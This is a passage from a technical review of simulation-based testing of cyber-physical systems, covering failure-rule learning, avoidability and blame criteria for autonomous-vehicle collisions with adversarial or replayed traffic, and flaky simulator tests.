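The surrogate method was significantly more accurate than random testing for 14 of the 16 requirements.

These figures are too low for an automatic filter. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 random tests fail. A model with a precision of 72% and a recall of 88% would flag 264 of these failures, along with about 103 tests that pass. A tester who discarded everything the model flagged would also lose most of the genuine failures, because it predicts failures regardless of their cause.

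Jodat and colleagues also compared their method with *Alhazen*, an earlier tool that learns decision trees to explain failures in programs with structured input, such as text that follows a grammar. They adapted it to numeric inputs and tested it on the four slow requirements. The trees learned from the surrogate data were significantly more accurate for three of them, with no significant difference for the fourth. The gap was small, with precision of 76% against 73% and recall of 85% against 83%. Since *Alhazen* was designed for structured input, this comparison is weak evidence of how well it works on the programs it was built for.

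The researchers warn against comparing methods by the number of failures found. Their method would have led by a large margin on that measure, because slight changes to one failing input produce many more failures from the same fault. It improved the accuracy of the failure models by only 2% to 14%.

### What the expert and the handbook confirmed

For the four slow requirements, Jodat and colleagues kept only the rules with 100% confidence, meaning every test in the data set that met the rule's condition had failed. They used a theorem prover to remove rules that other rules implied. This left seven rules for the traffic shaper and 56 for the autopilot.

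A network engineer with more than 25 years' experience approved all seven. Six of them set limits on individual classes close to thresholds that he already knew. One, for example, predicts failure when class 6 reaches 91% of its limit and class 7 reaches 87%. The remaining rule was new to him:

IF class 5 + class 6 + class 7 > 75% of their combined maximum, THEN FAIL

If each class had a maximum of 10 megabits a second, the combined maximum would be 30, and the rule would predict failure above 75% of that, or 22.5. Three flows of 8 megabits a second would exceed this limit, although each is at only 80% of its own maximum. The rule prompted an inspection of the traffic shaper's source code, which confirmed that these three classes have priority over the others, so their total must stay below a cap for the whole network to work well. The engineer could not have estimated the combination of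 classes or the 75%, and he said that he could not have formulated the rule from his existing tests and knowledge.

The aircraft handbook confirmed that 47 of the 56 rules learned for the autopilot, including the nose-down rule, describe spurious failures. The other nine remained undecided and may describe either further conditions under which the aircraft cannot climb or real faults in the autopilot.

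Without the surrogates, the initial sample would have yielded none of the 47 confirmed autopilot rules and only two of the seven network rules.

### Why a rule is only a candidate

A rule's form doesn't show whether the failures it describes are spurious. Suppose an autopilot has a bug that switches it off whenever the throttle exceeds 0.9. Every such flight fails, so the method could learn "IF throttle > 0.9, THEN FAIL" with 100% confidence. This rule has the same form as the nose-down rule but describes a serious fault. A tester can tell them apart by checking the handbook, which requires a high throttle for climbing and rules out a lowered nose. Discarding both rules because the system always fails under those conditions would discard the evidence of the fault.

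A wrong oracle can also make a whole region fail. Nejati and colleagues describe such a case from a yearly competition between testing tools. In 2020, the team behind *ARIsTEO*, a tool that uses surrogates, reversed one subtraction in a requirement for a chain of five cars. The tool found a violation in all 50 trials, always in the first simulation. After the team corrected the requirement and the length of the simulation, the tool found none in 2021 or 2022. A rule learner given the 2020 results might have concluded that the cars fail on every input. Jodat and colleagues left out benchmark models whose requirements failed on all inputs, so their experiments do not cover this kind of error.

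Some doubt remains about the network rule, even though the expert approved it. Every traffic shaper must fail at some load, but the 75% figure comes from one setup running one algorithm, CAKE. If another algorithm kept the calls clear up to 80%, failures between 75% and 80% would count against CAKE under the comparison criterion. The source code shows why a cap exists, but not why it has to be that low.

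The predicted labels introduce a different risk because the band in step 3 uses an average error, and individual predictions can be much further off. Suppose the errors on four held-out tests are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 6.5, which average 2. A new test with a predicted fitness of 3 then gets a band from 1 to 5 and counts as a pass. If its prediction is as far off as the worst of the four, its true fitness could be −3.5.

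Small failing regions are the most likely to disappear in this way. If a fault shows up only in one hundredth of the throttle's range, a sample of 200 random flights, each with a constant throttle, has a 13% chance of missing that range. The surrogate may then predict passes by a wide margin there, and since the loop only runs tests whose band crosses zero, it may never run one that would expose the fault. The method is good at mapping large failing regions, but testers still need an ordinary search to find small ones.

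The reliability of a 100% confidence also depends on how many tests the rule covers. If 10% of the tests in a region pass, 30 random tests from it will all fail about 4% of the time. Since RIPPER searches many possible rules for ones without exceptions, some will reach 100% by luck. It would be sensible to run a fresh batch of tests in a region before excluding it from testing.

The choice of quantities used in the rules can also hide faults. Jodat and colleagues argue that the target altitude cannot contribute to a failure condition, because the autopilot is required to reach every target in the range. But a faulty autopilot may still fail for every target above 3,000 metres, and rules that leave out the target altitude could not express that condition.

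Finally, the study included no self-driving system, and the researchers leave computer vision and driving to future work. The rules for the autopilot and the traffic shaper have two or three variables each, few enough for people to check. A camera image has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and a rule about individual pixels would mean nothing to an engineer. Someone would first have to describe the scenes using readable quantities such as fog density or the distance to a pedestrian.

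### Steering the search into failing regions

*NSGAII-DT*, a search algorithm from 2018, also learns where a system fails, but uses this knowledge to find more failures. An evolutionary search produces tests, and a decision tree divides all the tests so far into regions. The search continues inside the regions with the most critical tests, then the algorithm builds a new tree and repeats the process. The tree is a surrogate that guides the choice of tests but does not replace any simulations.

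The original experiment tested an emergency brake with a pedestrian crossing the road. In 24 hours, *NSGAII-DT* found 731 distinct critical scenarios, while the same evolutionary search without trees found 411. Nejati and colleagues repeated the experiment with an automated parking system and a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car. This time, *NSGAII-DT* found 1,733 scenarios and the search without trees found 639.

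Two scenarios count as distinct if they differ in at least one input, so moving the pedestrian by a centimetre produces a new one. The counts therefore show that the trees lead to failing regions faster, but not how many faults those regions contain. Some of the original failures were also invalid, because the pedestrian walked into the side of the car. For the repeat, the researchers measured the distance to the front of the car, to steer the search towards collisions in which the car hits the pedestrian.

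As another precaution, the original study's search favoured scenarios in which the car detected the pedestrian with high certainty but failed to stop. If the car never detects the pedestrian, the fault lies in the object detector and not in the brake under test.

*NSGAII-DT* has no way to avoid a failing region in which every failure is spurious. In the autopilot example, it would find the nose-down region and concentrate its tests there. A tester could avoid this by learning the rules first, having people confirm them, and removing only the confirmed regions from the search domain. Jodat and colleagues propose using their rules to guide test generation but have not yet tried it.

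### Assumptions that come with a proof

Gaaloul and colleagues look for an environment assumption under which the system always meets its requirement, rather than a region where it always fails. Their method expresses candidate assumptions as formulas and improves them with *genetic programming*, which recombines and alters the better formulas, much as a test generator does with tests. A *model checker*, a program that analyses a mathematical model of the system, then tries to prove that the requirement holds for every input that satisfies the formula.

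Such a proof covers untested inputs, which an error band or a 100% confidence cannot do. Because the formulas can contain arithmetic with several variables, the method can also find assumptions like the one for the ESAIL satellite, where no limit on a single input would have been enough. Gaaloul and colleagues report that the assumptions learned for their industrial model were close to those engineers had worked out by hand.

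They also describe a conflict between making an assumption *sound* and making it *informative*. An assumption is sound if the requirement holds whenever the assumption does, and informative if it covers as many acceptable inputs as possible. "The throttle is exactly 0.5 and the nose is exactly level" may be sound for an autopilot, but it covers almost none of the flights a pilot would make. A broader assumption is more useful but harder to prove, and it may include a few failing inputs. The method can give priority to either aim.

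Even a proven assumption needs some justification from outside the method. For example, if the autopilot switches itself off above a throttle of 0.9, a provably sound assumption may include "throttle ≤ 0.9", even though a pilot needs a high throttle to climb.

The two methods can work together. Failure rules identify inputs on which the system seems always to fail, and a proven assumption identifies inputs on which it cannot fail. On the inputs in between, the system sometimes passes and sometimes fails. A failure there is harder to dismiss as physically inevitable because the system succeeds on similar inputs, so these inputs are a good place to start looking for faults.

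### Tests that avoid trivial failures

Control engineers often assume that a system is *linear* when they design its controller. In a linear system, doubling a command doubles the response, adding two commands adds their responses, and giving a command later delays the response by the same amount. Under this assumption, a drone that overshoots to 0.22 metres when commanded to move 0.2 metres sideways will overshoot to 2.2 metres when commanded to move 2 metres.

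In *Testing CPS with Design Assumptions-Based Metamorphic Relations and Genetic Programming*, Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues (2024) use this assumption to generate tests and their expected results. They start with small, simple movements, for which linearity should hold, and record the responses. Genetic programming then scales, shifts and adds these movements to make complicated ones. Applying the same operations to the recorded responses gives the path a linear system would follow. The larger the average distance between this path and the real one, the more clearly the test violates the design assumption.

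A search for the largest violations would drift towards wild manoeuvres. A drone that has turned upside down will crash because the physics used in its design no longer applies, but nobody designed it to fly that way. Mandrioli and colleagues call such cases trivial failures and recognise them by a large *control error*, the average distance between the commanded and the actual path. Their fitness function, which the search tries to maximise, penalises it:

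fitness = violation of linearity ÷ b^(c × (control error − threshold))

For a small quadcopter, the threshold was 0.15 metres, and the best settings were b ≈ 2.72 and c = 6.66. A subtle failure with a violation of 0.16 metres and a control error of 0.15 metres has a fitness of 0.16. A crash in which both are 1.5 metres has a fitness of about 0.0002, so the search drops it.

The researchers tested the quadcopter, an engine-speed controller and a light aircraft. Evolving the tests worked better than generating them at random. For non-trivial failures, the violation of linearity was unrelated to the control error, so measuring it gives engineers new information. The penalty did not exclude every large error. Over ten repetitions, the average control error was 0.156 metres for the quadcopter and 2.29 metres for the aircraft, which exceeded the aircraft's threshold of 2 metres.

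This approach needs no expert to review each region, but the size of a deviation is a crude sign of spuriousness. A quadcopter that flies into a wall after a gentle command also has a large control error. The penalty would rank this test lower, along with the upside-down flights, even though it may show the worst fault. Jodat and colleagues avoid this problem by judging a failure by the inputs that led to it, but their method takes an expert's time.

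### Explaining a single failure

Failure rules describe many tests at once, but an engineer trying to understand a single failure may learn more from a *counterfactual*, a slightly changed input on which the system passes. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) presents *DeCaF*, a tool that searches for such inputs. A surrogate guides the search, and the simulator then runs each proposed input to check that the system passes.

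In one example, an automatic gearbox let the engine exceed 4,750 revolutions a minute within ten seconds. *DeCaF* found a passing test by changing the throttle in two intervals and the brake in one. It then summarised these changes as a readable condition, which begins with a throttle of at most 54.5 during the first 7.14 seconds. The other two changes come after 16 seconds, so they cannot have affected the result if the requirement covers only the first ten seconds.

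The researchers collected 402 failing tests from three automotive models. The most successful version of *DeCaF* picked the nearest passing tests from the existing data, guided by a model tree (a decision tree with a formula at the end of each branch). It found a working counterfactual for 82% of the failures. To check whether the changes were necessary, the researchers undid them one input at a time and reran the test. The average necessity score was only 0.55, so many of the changes were unnecessary. When the researchers generated new inputs that satisfied the readable conditions, only about 71% passed.

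A counterfactual can reveal a missing environment assumption. For the nose-down flight, it might be "raise the nose and open the throttle", which pilots are required to do under the handbook. For an autopilot that switches off at a high throttle, it would be "keep the throttle below 0.9", a requirement that is not in the handbook. Ghazal and colleagues stress that debugging has to separate real bugs from violated assumptions. Their tool shows which change makes the failure disappear, but an engineer has to decide whether the original input was legitimate.

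Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, instead look for the smallest part of a scene that is enough to cause the failure. They simulated a car, controlled by a neural network, on a track with obstacles. After a crash, their algorithm removes obstacles and reruns the simulation to find the smallest set with which the car still hits the same obstacle. A crash into a different obstacle does not count, because it would need its own explanation. Obstacles that the car never observed cannot be part of the explanation.

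In 32 crashes on tracks with 6 to 15 obstacles, the explanations typically contained only two or three of the obstacles, which makes it much easier to see whether the test was fair. Three obstacles that block the full width of the track suggest that the crash was unavoidable, but if two obstacles on a wide, open track are enough to cause a crash, the controller may be at fault.

Trying every combination of observed obstacles took a median of 1,152 simulations on the tracks with 15 obstacles. A faster version first removes obstacles at random to estimate each one's *responsibility* for the crash. An obstacle has a responsibility of 1 if removing it alone changes the outcome, and ½ if one other obstacle must also be removed. The algorithm then adds obstacles in order of responsibility until the crash recurs, and trims the resulting set. With 200 random trials, this reduced the median to 399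 simulations and still found explanations of minimal size. With only six obstacles, the full search needed fewer simulations than this method, at 64.

*Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) refines this measure by moving obstacles instead of removing them. If the smallest change that prevents the crash has size d, the obstacles involved have a responsibility of 1 ÷ (1 + d). In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles would have changed the outcome, so the older measure gave all five a responsibility of 1. The new measure gave them values from 0.36 to 0.90, and the three highest belonged to the obstacles that made up the explanation. In two simulators, with 100 crashes on each of 15 types of track, ranking obstacles by the new measure consistently found explanations in fewer simulations than ranking them by the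 older one.

None of these explanations proves that a crash was avoidable, because the methods change the test and not the controller. But the same simulations can show this under the relaxation criterion, since removing an obstacle never makes a track harder. If the car finishes a track with obstacles 1, 2 and 3 but crashes when only 1 and 2 are present, the crash was avoidable. A search through combinations of obstacles can produce such pairs of runs without extra simulations.

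## Experiments with adversarial traffic: who caused the collision

In the tests of the autopilot and the traffic shaper, the generator fixed every input before the run began. In a traffic test, the generator can also drive other vehicles during the run and react to the ego vehicle. Researchers call a vehicle controlled this way an *adversary*. Its behaviour is a long series of decisions, which is hard to describe in a rule with two or three variables. Most of these experiments therefore use the recording of each collision to assess which vehicle caused it.

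### How an adversary learns to ram

An adversary trained by *reinforcement learning* tries actions, receives a reward at the end of each run, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn the most. If every collision earns one point, swerving into the ego vehicle from the next lane might earn it in 90 of 100 attempts. Slowing down gently from a fair distance ahead causes a collision only if the ego vehicle's braking is faulty, perhaps in 3 of 100. The adversary therefore learns to swerve and rarely tries the manoeuvre that could expose the fault.

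Evolutionary searches can produce the same result. In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) compared their generator with *PAFOT*, which evolves the positions and speeds of two vehicles around the ego vehicle. *PAFOT* caused more collisions per simulated hour than any other method they tried, but the rate varied widely because a few runs produced bursts of almost instant crashes. They suggest that the search in these runs probably converged on placing a vehicle right beside the ego vehicle.

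The obvious remedy is to reward the adversary only for collisions it did not cause. This requires a program that can assign blame after each of several thousand runs.

### The safe-distance formula

In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk and colleagues base that decision on the gap between the two vehicles when the adversary starts its manoeuvre. If the adversary is in front and both vehicles can brake equally hard, their formula becomes:

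safe distance = (v_f² − v_l²) ÷ (2b) + v_f × τ + d_min

Here v_f is the speed of the following ego vehicle, v_l the speed of the leading adversary, b the braking of both vehicles, τ the ego vehicle's reaction time and d_min a minimum gap. The first term is the difference between the two stopping distances. The second is how far the ego vehicle travels before it begins to brake.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 metres a second and the adversary at 20. Both can brake at 5 metres per second squared, the reaction time is 0.2 seconds and the minimum gap is 5 metres, as in the experiments:

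- difference in stopping distance: (625 − 400) ÷ 10 = 22.5 m
- distance covered while reacting: 25 × 0.2 = 5 m
- minimum gap: 5 m
- safe distance: 32.5 m

If the adversary cuts in 35 metres ahead and a collision follows, the failure counts against the ego vehicle because the adversary left enough distance. Raising the reaction time to 1 second increases the middle term to 25 metres and the safe distance to 52.5 metres. The same cut-in is then 17.5 metres too close, so the collision counts against the adversary.

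The verdict therefore depends on the reaction time chosen. Humeniuk and colleagues chose 0.2 seconds because reports put the expected reaction time of automated driving systems at around 0.1 seconds, while an earlier tool, *DeepCollision*, assumed no delay. A human driver needs closer to one second. The figure should come from the requirement, not from measurements of the system under test. If slow image processing makes a car take a full second to react, using that second in the formula would hide the fault that testers are looking for.

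Blame also depends on how hard each vehicle can brake. If the ego vehicle could brake at 8 metres per second squared and the adversary still only at 5, the safe distance with a 1-second reaction time would be about 29 metres, and the ego vehicle would be to blame again.

When the speeds match, the formula can also give a safe distance so short that few human drivers would call the cut-in fair. If both vehicles are travelling at 25 metres a second, the first term is zero and the safe distance is 10 metres, which the ego vehicle covers in 0.4 seconds.

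The formula, however, allows for the possibility that the leading vehicle brakes to a standstill. If the adversary cuts in 35 metres ahead and holds 20 metres a second, the ego vehicle closes the gap at 5 metres a second and has 7 seconds to slow down. A driver with a 1-second reaction time could easily avoid that collision, but the ego vehicle would still be excused under the 52.5-metre limit.

### Three rules for an invalid collision

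*Dynasto* applies the formula through three rules written in *signal temporal logic*, a notation for statements about how measured quantities change over time. After a collision, a program checks whether any of the following happened at some moment between the start of the run and the impact:

1. **Unsafe cut-in.** The adversary moved into the ego vehicle's lane ahead of it, with less than the safe distance between them.
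2. **Unsafe braking.** The adversary braked in front of the ego vehicle in the same lane, with less than the safe distance between them.
3. **Rear hit.** The ego vehicle was in front in the same lane and the adversary accelerated behind it.

If any rule applies, the collision is invalid and the generator discards it. Otherwise, Humeniuk and colleagues call it a valid failure. While the vehicles are in different lanes, a separate sideways distance replaces the formula above. The rules cover four two-vehicle situations from ISO 34502, an international standard for highway test scenarios. The researchers calibrated the rules on 50 scenarios they had labelled by hand.

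The rules are easy to check because their conditions need only hold "at some moment", but what happened at that moment may not have caused the collision. Suppose the adversary cuts in too closely, no harm results, and half a minute later the ego vehicle changes lanes into it. The first rule still applies because of the earlier cut-in, so the generator would discard a genuine failure.

The rear-hit rule can also miss collisions that the adversary caused, because it checks only for acceleration. It does not trigger when an adversary catches up at a constant speed and hits the ego vehicle from behind. This is correct if the ego vehicle has just pulled out in front of the adversary, but not if the ego vehicle has been driving steadily in its lane.

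### The reward and what it achieved

The adversary's reward has two parts. At every step during which it is closer than the safe distance, it earns the missing share of that distance:

step reward = (safe distance − current distance) ÷ safe distance

At 13 metres, with a safe distance of 32.5, this comes to 0.6. The second part depends on the verdict after a collision. A valid failure adds 30 points, while an invalid one subtracts a fifth of the shortfall from the safe distance, measured when the unsafe manoeuvre began. A cut-in at 12.5 metres therefore subtracts (32.5 − 12.5) ÷ 5 = 4 points.

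An adversary that spends 20 steps at 13 metres collects 12 points. A valid collision then raises its total to 42, while an invalid one with a 4-point penalty lowers it to 8. Ramming can therefore still leave the adversary with a positive total, but a much smaller one than provoking a mistake.

Humeniuk and colleagues tested two ego controllers in HighwayEnv, a simple two-dimensional simulator, with one adversary on a two-lane road. They used the first 3,000 runs of each 4,000-run budget to train the adversary. In the last 1,000, a genetic algorithm replayed the adversary's recorded actions from valid failures with different starting positions, speeds and lanes. The ego vehicle responded live, and they checked every new collision against the three rules.

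This two-step method found 60% to 70% more valid failures than an adversary trained by reinforcement learning alone. That adversary already had the reward described above, so the gain comes from varying the starting conditions and is not evidence of the rules' value. More direct evidence about the rules comes from an adversary in earlier work, which could react to the ego vehicle but was rewarded equally for every collision. It found fewer valid failures than a genetic algorithm that fixed all the adversary's actions in advance, so the ability to react did not make up for the wrong reward.

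Roughly 200 valid failures per controller remained after duplicates were removed, and a clustering program grouped them into about 12 patterns. In recordings from these groups, the researchers saw the ego vehicle change lanes into a neighbouring car, fail to brake for a slowing one, or pull out with too little room and get hit from behind. These are convincing faults, but the counts are less convincing because the same three rules were used both to reward the adversary and to count valid failures. If the adversary had found a way to satisfy the rules while driving unfairly, the resulting collisions would have been counted as valid.

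### How many reported violations were the ego vehicle's

In *DYNNPC*, Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024) measured how bad the problem is in existing generators. They cite an earlier study that produced 1,109 violations in 240 hours of testing. Manual diagnosis showed that another vehicle was at fault in all of them.

Lu and colleagues compared five generators by using each to test Apollo, Baidu's driving software, on a straight four-lane road and at a crossroads with traffic lights. Each generator had five 12-hour runs, with up to four vehicles in a scenario. A violation was a collision, illegally crossing a line, running a red light or failing to reach the destination. To decide who had caused a violation, they used a diagnosis tool built on a language model, a second tool that traces the chain of causes for collisions, and manual checks. The table gives the false-positive rate, which is the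 share of reported violations that the ego vehicle did not cause.

| Generator | Straight road | Crossroads |
|---|---|---|
| *AV-Fuzzer* | 85% | not run |
| *AutoFuzz* | 83% | 86% |
| *CRISCO* | 51% | 68% |
| *BehAVExplor* | 26% | 44% |
| *DynNPC* | 19% | 18% |

Ranking the generators by all reported violations would give a very different order from ranking them by the violations the ego vehicle caused. On the straight road, *AV-Fuzzer* reported the most violations, about 246 per run, but the ego vehicle caused only 37 of them. *DynNPC* reported 190, and the ego vehicle caused 153 of them.

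The four older generators fix the other vehicles' manoeuvres before the run starts, so a lane change that was harmless in one run can cause a side-on crash in the next if the ego vehicle is slightly further along. In *DynNPC*, the other vehicles choose their manoeuvres during the run. They must obey traffic lights and signal before changing lanes. They can brake or change lanes in front of the ego vehicle only if they are at least 30 metres away, and when behind it, they must not accelerate beyond its speed. Within these limits, they can yield, overtake or drive aggressively.

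Nearly a fifth of the violations were still false positives. Lu and colleagues attribute them mainly to aggressive lane changes that respect the 30-metre limit but leave the ego vehicle too little time. The safe-distance formula requires 32.5 metres at speeds of 25 and 20 metres a second, even with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, so 30 metres can be too short. It requires only 7 metres when both vehicles travel at 10 metres a second, so the fixed limit also rules out many fair tests. A higher threshold reduces the false positives but makes the traffic less aggressive.

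One of the failures blamed on the ego vehicle began when two other cars collided during a lane change and stopped well ahead. Apollo merged the two wrecks into one large obstacle in the adjacent lane, no longer detected the car blocking its own lane, and drove into it. A rule that blames whoever made the first mistake would have excused Apollo, even though real cars have to stop for accidents and Apollo had room to do so.

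### One avoidability test, two controllers

Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim asked whether the ego vehicle could have avoided a collision, rather than who caused it. Their generator uses two language models. A small "student" model writes scenarios for two adversaries, and a stronger "teacher" model gives it new instructions when collisions are no longer becoming more frequent or happening sooner. In the CARLA simulator, about 91% of the scenarios ended in a collision.

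Their avoidability test looks at the last two seconds before impact. It calls the collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the ego vehicle had at least 5 metres of free space to one side, or if the clear distance ahead exceeded:

stopping distance = v² ÷ (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 m

At the speed limit of 60 miles an hour (26.8 metres a second), this is about 57 metres.

With CARLA's built-in autopilot driving at the speed limit, the test classed 39.8% of collisions as avoidable. When Ghazal and colleagues replaced the autopilot with a version of TransFuser, a neural-network controller, and kept the map, speed limit and generator the same, the share rose to 84.1%.

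The share of collisions that were avoidable was about twice as high for TransFuser as for the autopilot, mostly because TransFuser had fewer unavoidable collisions. It averaged 36 unavoidable collisions per run, compared with roughly 245 for the autopilot, while avoidable collisions rose only from 165 to 192. The averages also imply that TransFuser drove about 310 scenarios per run and the autopilot about 450, so the two may not have faced the same traffic.

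Speed alone had almost as large an effect. When the built-in autopilot drove 20% slower, the required stopping distance fell from about 57 to 37 metres and the avoidable share rose to 80.3%. The same change raised the share from 24% to 79% for *ChatScene*, another generator based on a language model, but left it at 31% for *PAFOT*. The avoidable share depends on the generator, the controller and the speed together. A higher share does not mean a worse driver, because a slower car needs less room to stop and so more of its collisions count as avoidable.

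Ghazal and colleagues describe the thresholds as heuristic and the result as weak evidence that a failure exposes a correctable fault. The test can err in both directions. Five metres of free space doesn't help a tenth of a second before impact, because a car swerving at 5 metres per second squared moves only 2.5 centimetres sideways in that time. The stopping-distance condition treats the vehicle ahead as stationary. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 26.8 metres per second, 4 metres behind a lorry travelling at 24.8. Braking at 6.5 metres per second squared would match the lorry's speed after the gap had closed by about 30 centimetres, but the test requires 57 metres of clear road.

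The methods can give opposite verdicts on the cut-in at 35 metres. If the adversary brakes as soon as it has cut in and the ego vehicle does nothing, they collide after 2.9 seconds. Under the safe-distance formula with a 0.2-second reaction time, the ego vehicle is to blame, and it would have stopped in time if it had reacted that fast. The avoidability test requires about 50 metres of clear road at 25 metres a second. The gap was never more than 35 metres, so unless there was space to one side, the collision counts as unavoidable under this test, even though the ego vehicle never braked.

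### Why replayed cars run into the ego vehicle

Replayed traffic, like adversarial traffic, can cause unfair collisions. Many driving simulators reproduce traffic from real recordings, with every vehicle following its recorded path and timing. This traffic is realistic only as long as the ego vehicle does what the recording car did.

Suppose the recording car drove at 10 metres a second with another car 15 metres behind it at the same speed. In the simulation, the driving system under test takes the recording car's place and drives at a more cautious 8 metres a second. The car behind still follows its recorded timing, so it gains 2 metres every second and hits the system's car after 7.5 seconds. The rear car cannot brake because its driver had no reason to in the recording. The more a system's driving differs from the original driver's, the more often this happens, however safely the system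 drives.

*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by running the same scenes with both kinds of traffic. It turns recorded drives into three-dimensional scenes and renders what the cameras and laser scanner would see from the ego vehicle's new position. In the reactive version, each car follows its recorded path and speed until the ego vehicle or another car gets in its way. A standard car-following formula, the *Intelligent Driver Model*, then makes it brake, and once the way is clear the car catches up with its recorded timing.

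The researchers tested four neural-network planners in 55 scenes and obtained 656 pairs of runs, with both runs in a pair sharing the same scene and starting conditions. They counted a collision as the ego vehicle's fault unless the ego vehicle was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind.

| Runs ending in a collision, out of 656 | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle not at fault | 195 | 9 |
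| Ego vehicle at fault | 113 | 139 |

With replayed traffic, 63% of the collisions were not the ego vehicle's fault. Of these, 98% were rear-end collisions. The ego vehicle had braked harder than 4 metres per second squared in only 6% of cases, so its sudden braking does not explain them. Nearly all of the not-at-fault collisions disappeared when the other cars could react.

At-fault collisions rose by 4 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 10, so the experiment shows no clear change. *AETHER* nevertheless states in its summary that replay undercounts collisions caused by the ego vehicle. A real increase is plausible for two reasons. A run ends at a collision, so a rear-end crash can stop it before the ego vehicle makes a mistake of its own. The reactive version also adds vehicles where traffic is thin, so there are more vehicles for the ego vehicle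 to hit. More scenes would be needed to establish an increase.

The four planners ranked in the same order with both kinds of traffic, although adjacent planners were too close to separate. Replay may therefore be adequate for a rough comparison of systems. A developer using replay to find out what to repair would waste most of the effort, because nearly two thirds of the crashes would not trace back to a fault in the planner.

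The reconstructed images also get worse as the ego vehicle moves away from the recorded route. Li and colleagues mark a step as trusted if the vehicle is within 2 or 3 metres of the route, depending on the planner, and within 10 degrees of the recorded heading. Only 64% of the at-fault collisions in reactive traffic happened in a trusted step. The researchers report the other collisions separately because poor images may have contributed to them.

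Reactive cars can also avoid collisions too easily. They respond to the ego vehicle at once and can brake at up to 9 metres per second squared in an emergency, which real drivers often fail to do. A planner that slows down for no reason may therefore cause accidents on a real road but none in this simulator. Li and colleagues did not test how closely their traffic matches real driving, and pedestrians in this experiment still followed their recorded movements.

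### At-fault rules and the human reference

Benchmarks that compare driving systems need a rule for assigning fault that is simple enough to apply to thousands of runs. nuPlan, a widely used benchmark built from recorded drives, classifies collisions by which part of the ego vehicle was involved and what the vehicle was doing. The ego vehicle is at fault if it hits a stationary vehicle or object, or if its front hits anything else. It is at fault for a side collision only if it was straddling lanes or outside the drivable area. It is not at fault if it was stationary or if something hit it from behind.

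Even such simple rules can assign fault differently. If another car drifts sideways into an ego vehicle that is keeping to its lane, the ego vehicle is not at fault under nuPlan's rule, but it is under the rule in *AETHER*, because it was moving and was not hit from behind. Some of the 139 at-fault collisions may be of this kind.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a comparison with the human driver to NAVSIM v2, a benchmark for planners that work from camera images. Other vehicles react to the ego vehicle, as in *AETHER*, while pedestrians replay their recorded movements. The score for a scene is:

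score = ∏ f(penalty terms) × Σ w · f(quality terms) ÷ Σ w

The four penalty terms, multiplied together, are for at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and running red lights. A zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. The five quality terms are progress and time to collision, each with a weight w of 5, and lane keeping and two measures of comfort, each with a weight of 2. The filter f works on each term separately:

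- f = 1 if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule in the same scene;
- f = the planner's own score on that term otherwise.

Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane and the planner goes round it through the oncoming lane. The planner scores 0 for driving direction and lane keeping, 0.8 for progress and 1 for everything else. Without the filter, its total is 0. If the human driver also went round the van and broke the same two rules, both zeros become ones and the total is (5 × 0.8 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 2) ÷ 16 = 0.94. The filter removes a false alarm that would penalise sensible driving. It also helps with labelling errors. If the map wrongly marks part of the road as undrivable, the human driver will have "left" the road as well, so the filter cancels the planner's penalty.

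Human drivers make mistakes too. If the driver in the recording ran a red light, a planner that runs the same light receives no penalty, even if the human crossed a moment after the change and the planner three seconds later, because the filter as described compares only whether each of them broke the rule. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could hide important failures, since human driving is not always a good standard for safety, but they have not resolved this trade-off. A cautious user could list the filtered violations separately and have someone review those involving collisions or red lights, where a shared mistake is most dangerous.

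### Blameless but badly driven

A more general weakness of rules for assigning blame is that a driver can be legally in the right and still drive badly. Lu and colleagues give the example of an ego vehicle that enters a junction on green and is struck by a fast car running the red light. They consider this a violation that provides no information about the driving system. They are right if a building hid the other car until the last moment. But if the other car was in plain view for three seconds and the ego vehicle had room to stop, continuing was bad driving even on a green light.

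Lu and colleagues write that a driving system should behave safely even around vehicles that break the rules, unless their behaviour is completely unreasonable or physically impossible to handle. The question of whether a system should allow for other vehicles' violations also came up on a real test track, when the automated vehicle at Mcity did not give up its right of way.

Rules that excuse every rear-end collision are especially lenient. Under nuPlan's rule, a car that crawls along a fast road, or stops there for no reason, is never at fault when another vehicle hits it from behind. The figures from *AETHER* suggest that sudden braking is not the usual cause of these collisions, but they do not show whether the planners were driving at a sensible speed. One could check this by comparing the ego vehicle's speed with the recorded driver's before each rear-end collision.

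For each collision, testers can record which vehicle broke a rule and whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash given what it could detect. This keeps them from discarding avoidable collisions just because another vehicle was at fault. If another vehicle broke a rule and the ego vehicle could not have avoided the crash, testers can set the collision aside. If the ego vehicle had time to respond, engineers should still examine the collision, and how urgently depends on how often real drivers behave as the other vehicle did.

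## Rerunning failures in the same simulator and in others

The methods for assigning blame judge a recording of a single run, but the collision may not happen when the same test runs again. An intermittent failure could be a glitch in the simulator or a real fault that appears only when the timing is slightly different. A tester who discards every failure that does not repeat will therefore discard real faults along with the glitches.

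### Why the same test gives different results

A driving test runs several programs at once. The simulator moves the vehicles and draws the camera images, while the driving software reads the images and sends back commands. If an image arrives a twentieth of a second late, a car travelling at 20 metres a second moves a metre further before it can respond.

*Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) lists several other possible causes. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. When several processors share the addition, the order may differ from run to run. Some programs schedule tasks by the computer's clock instead of simulated time, so a slow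 machine can produce a different run. Many simulators also rely on game engines, whose makers may value fast graphics more than exact repetition.

The system under test can be random too. Some robot controllers, for example, turn random numbers into movements.

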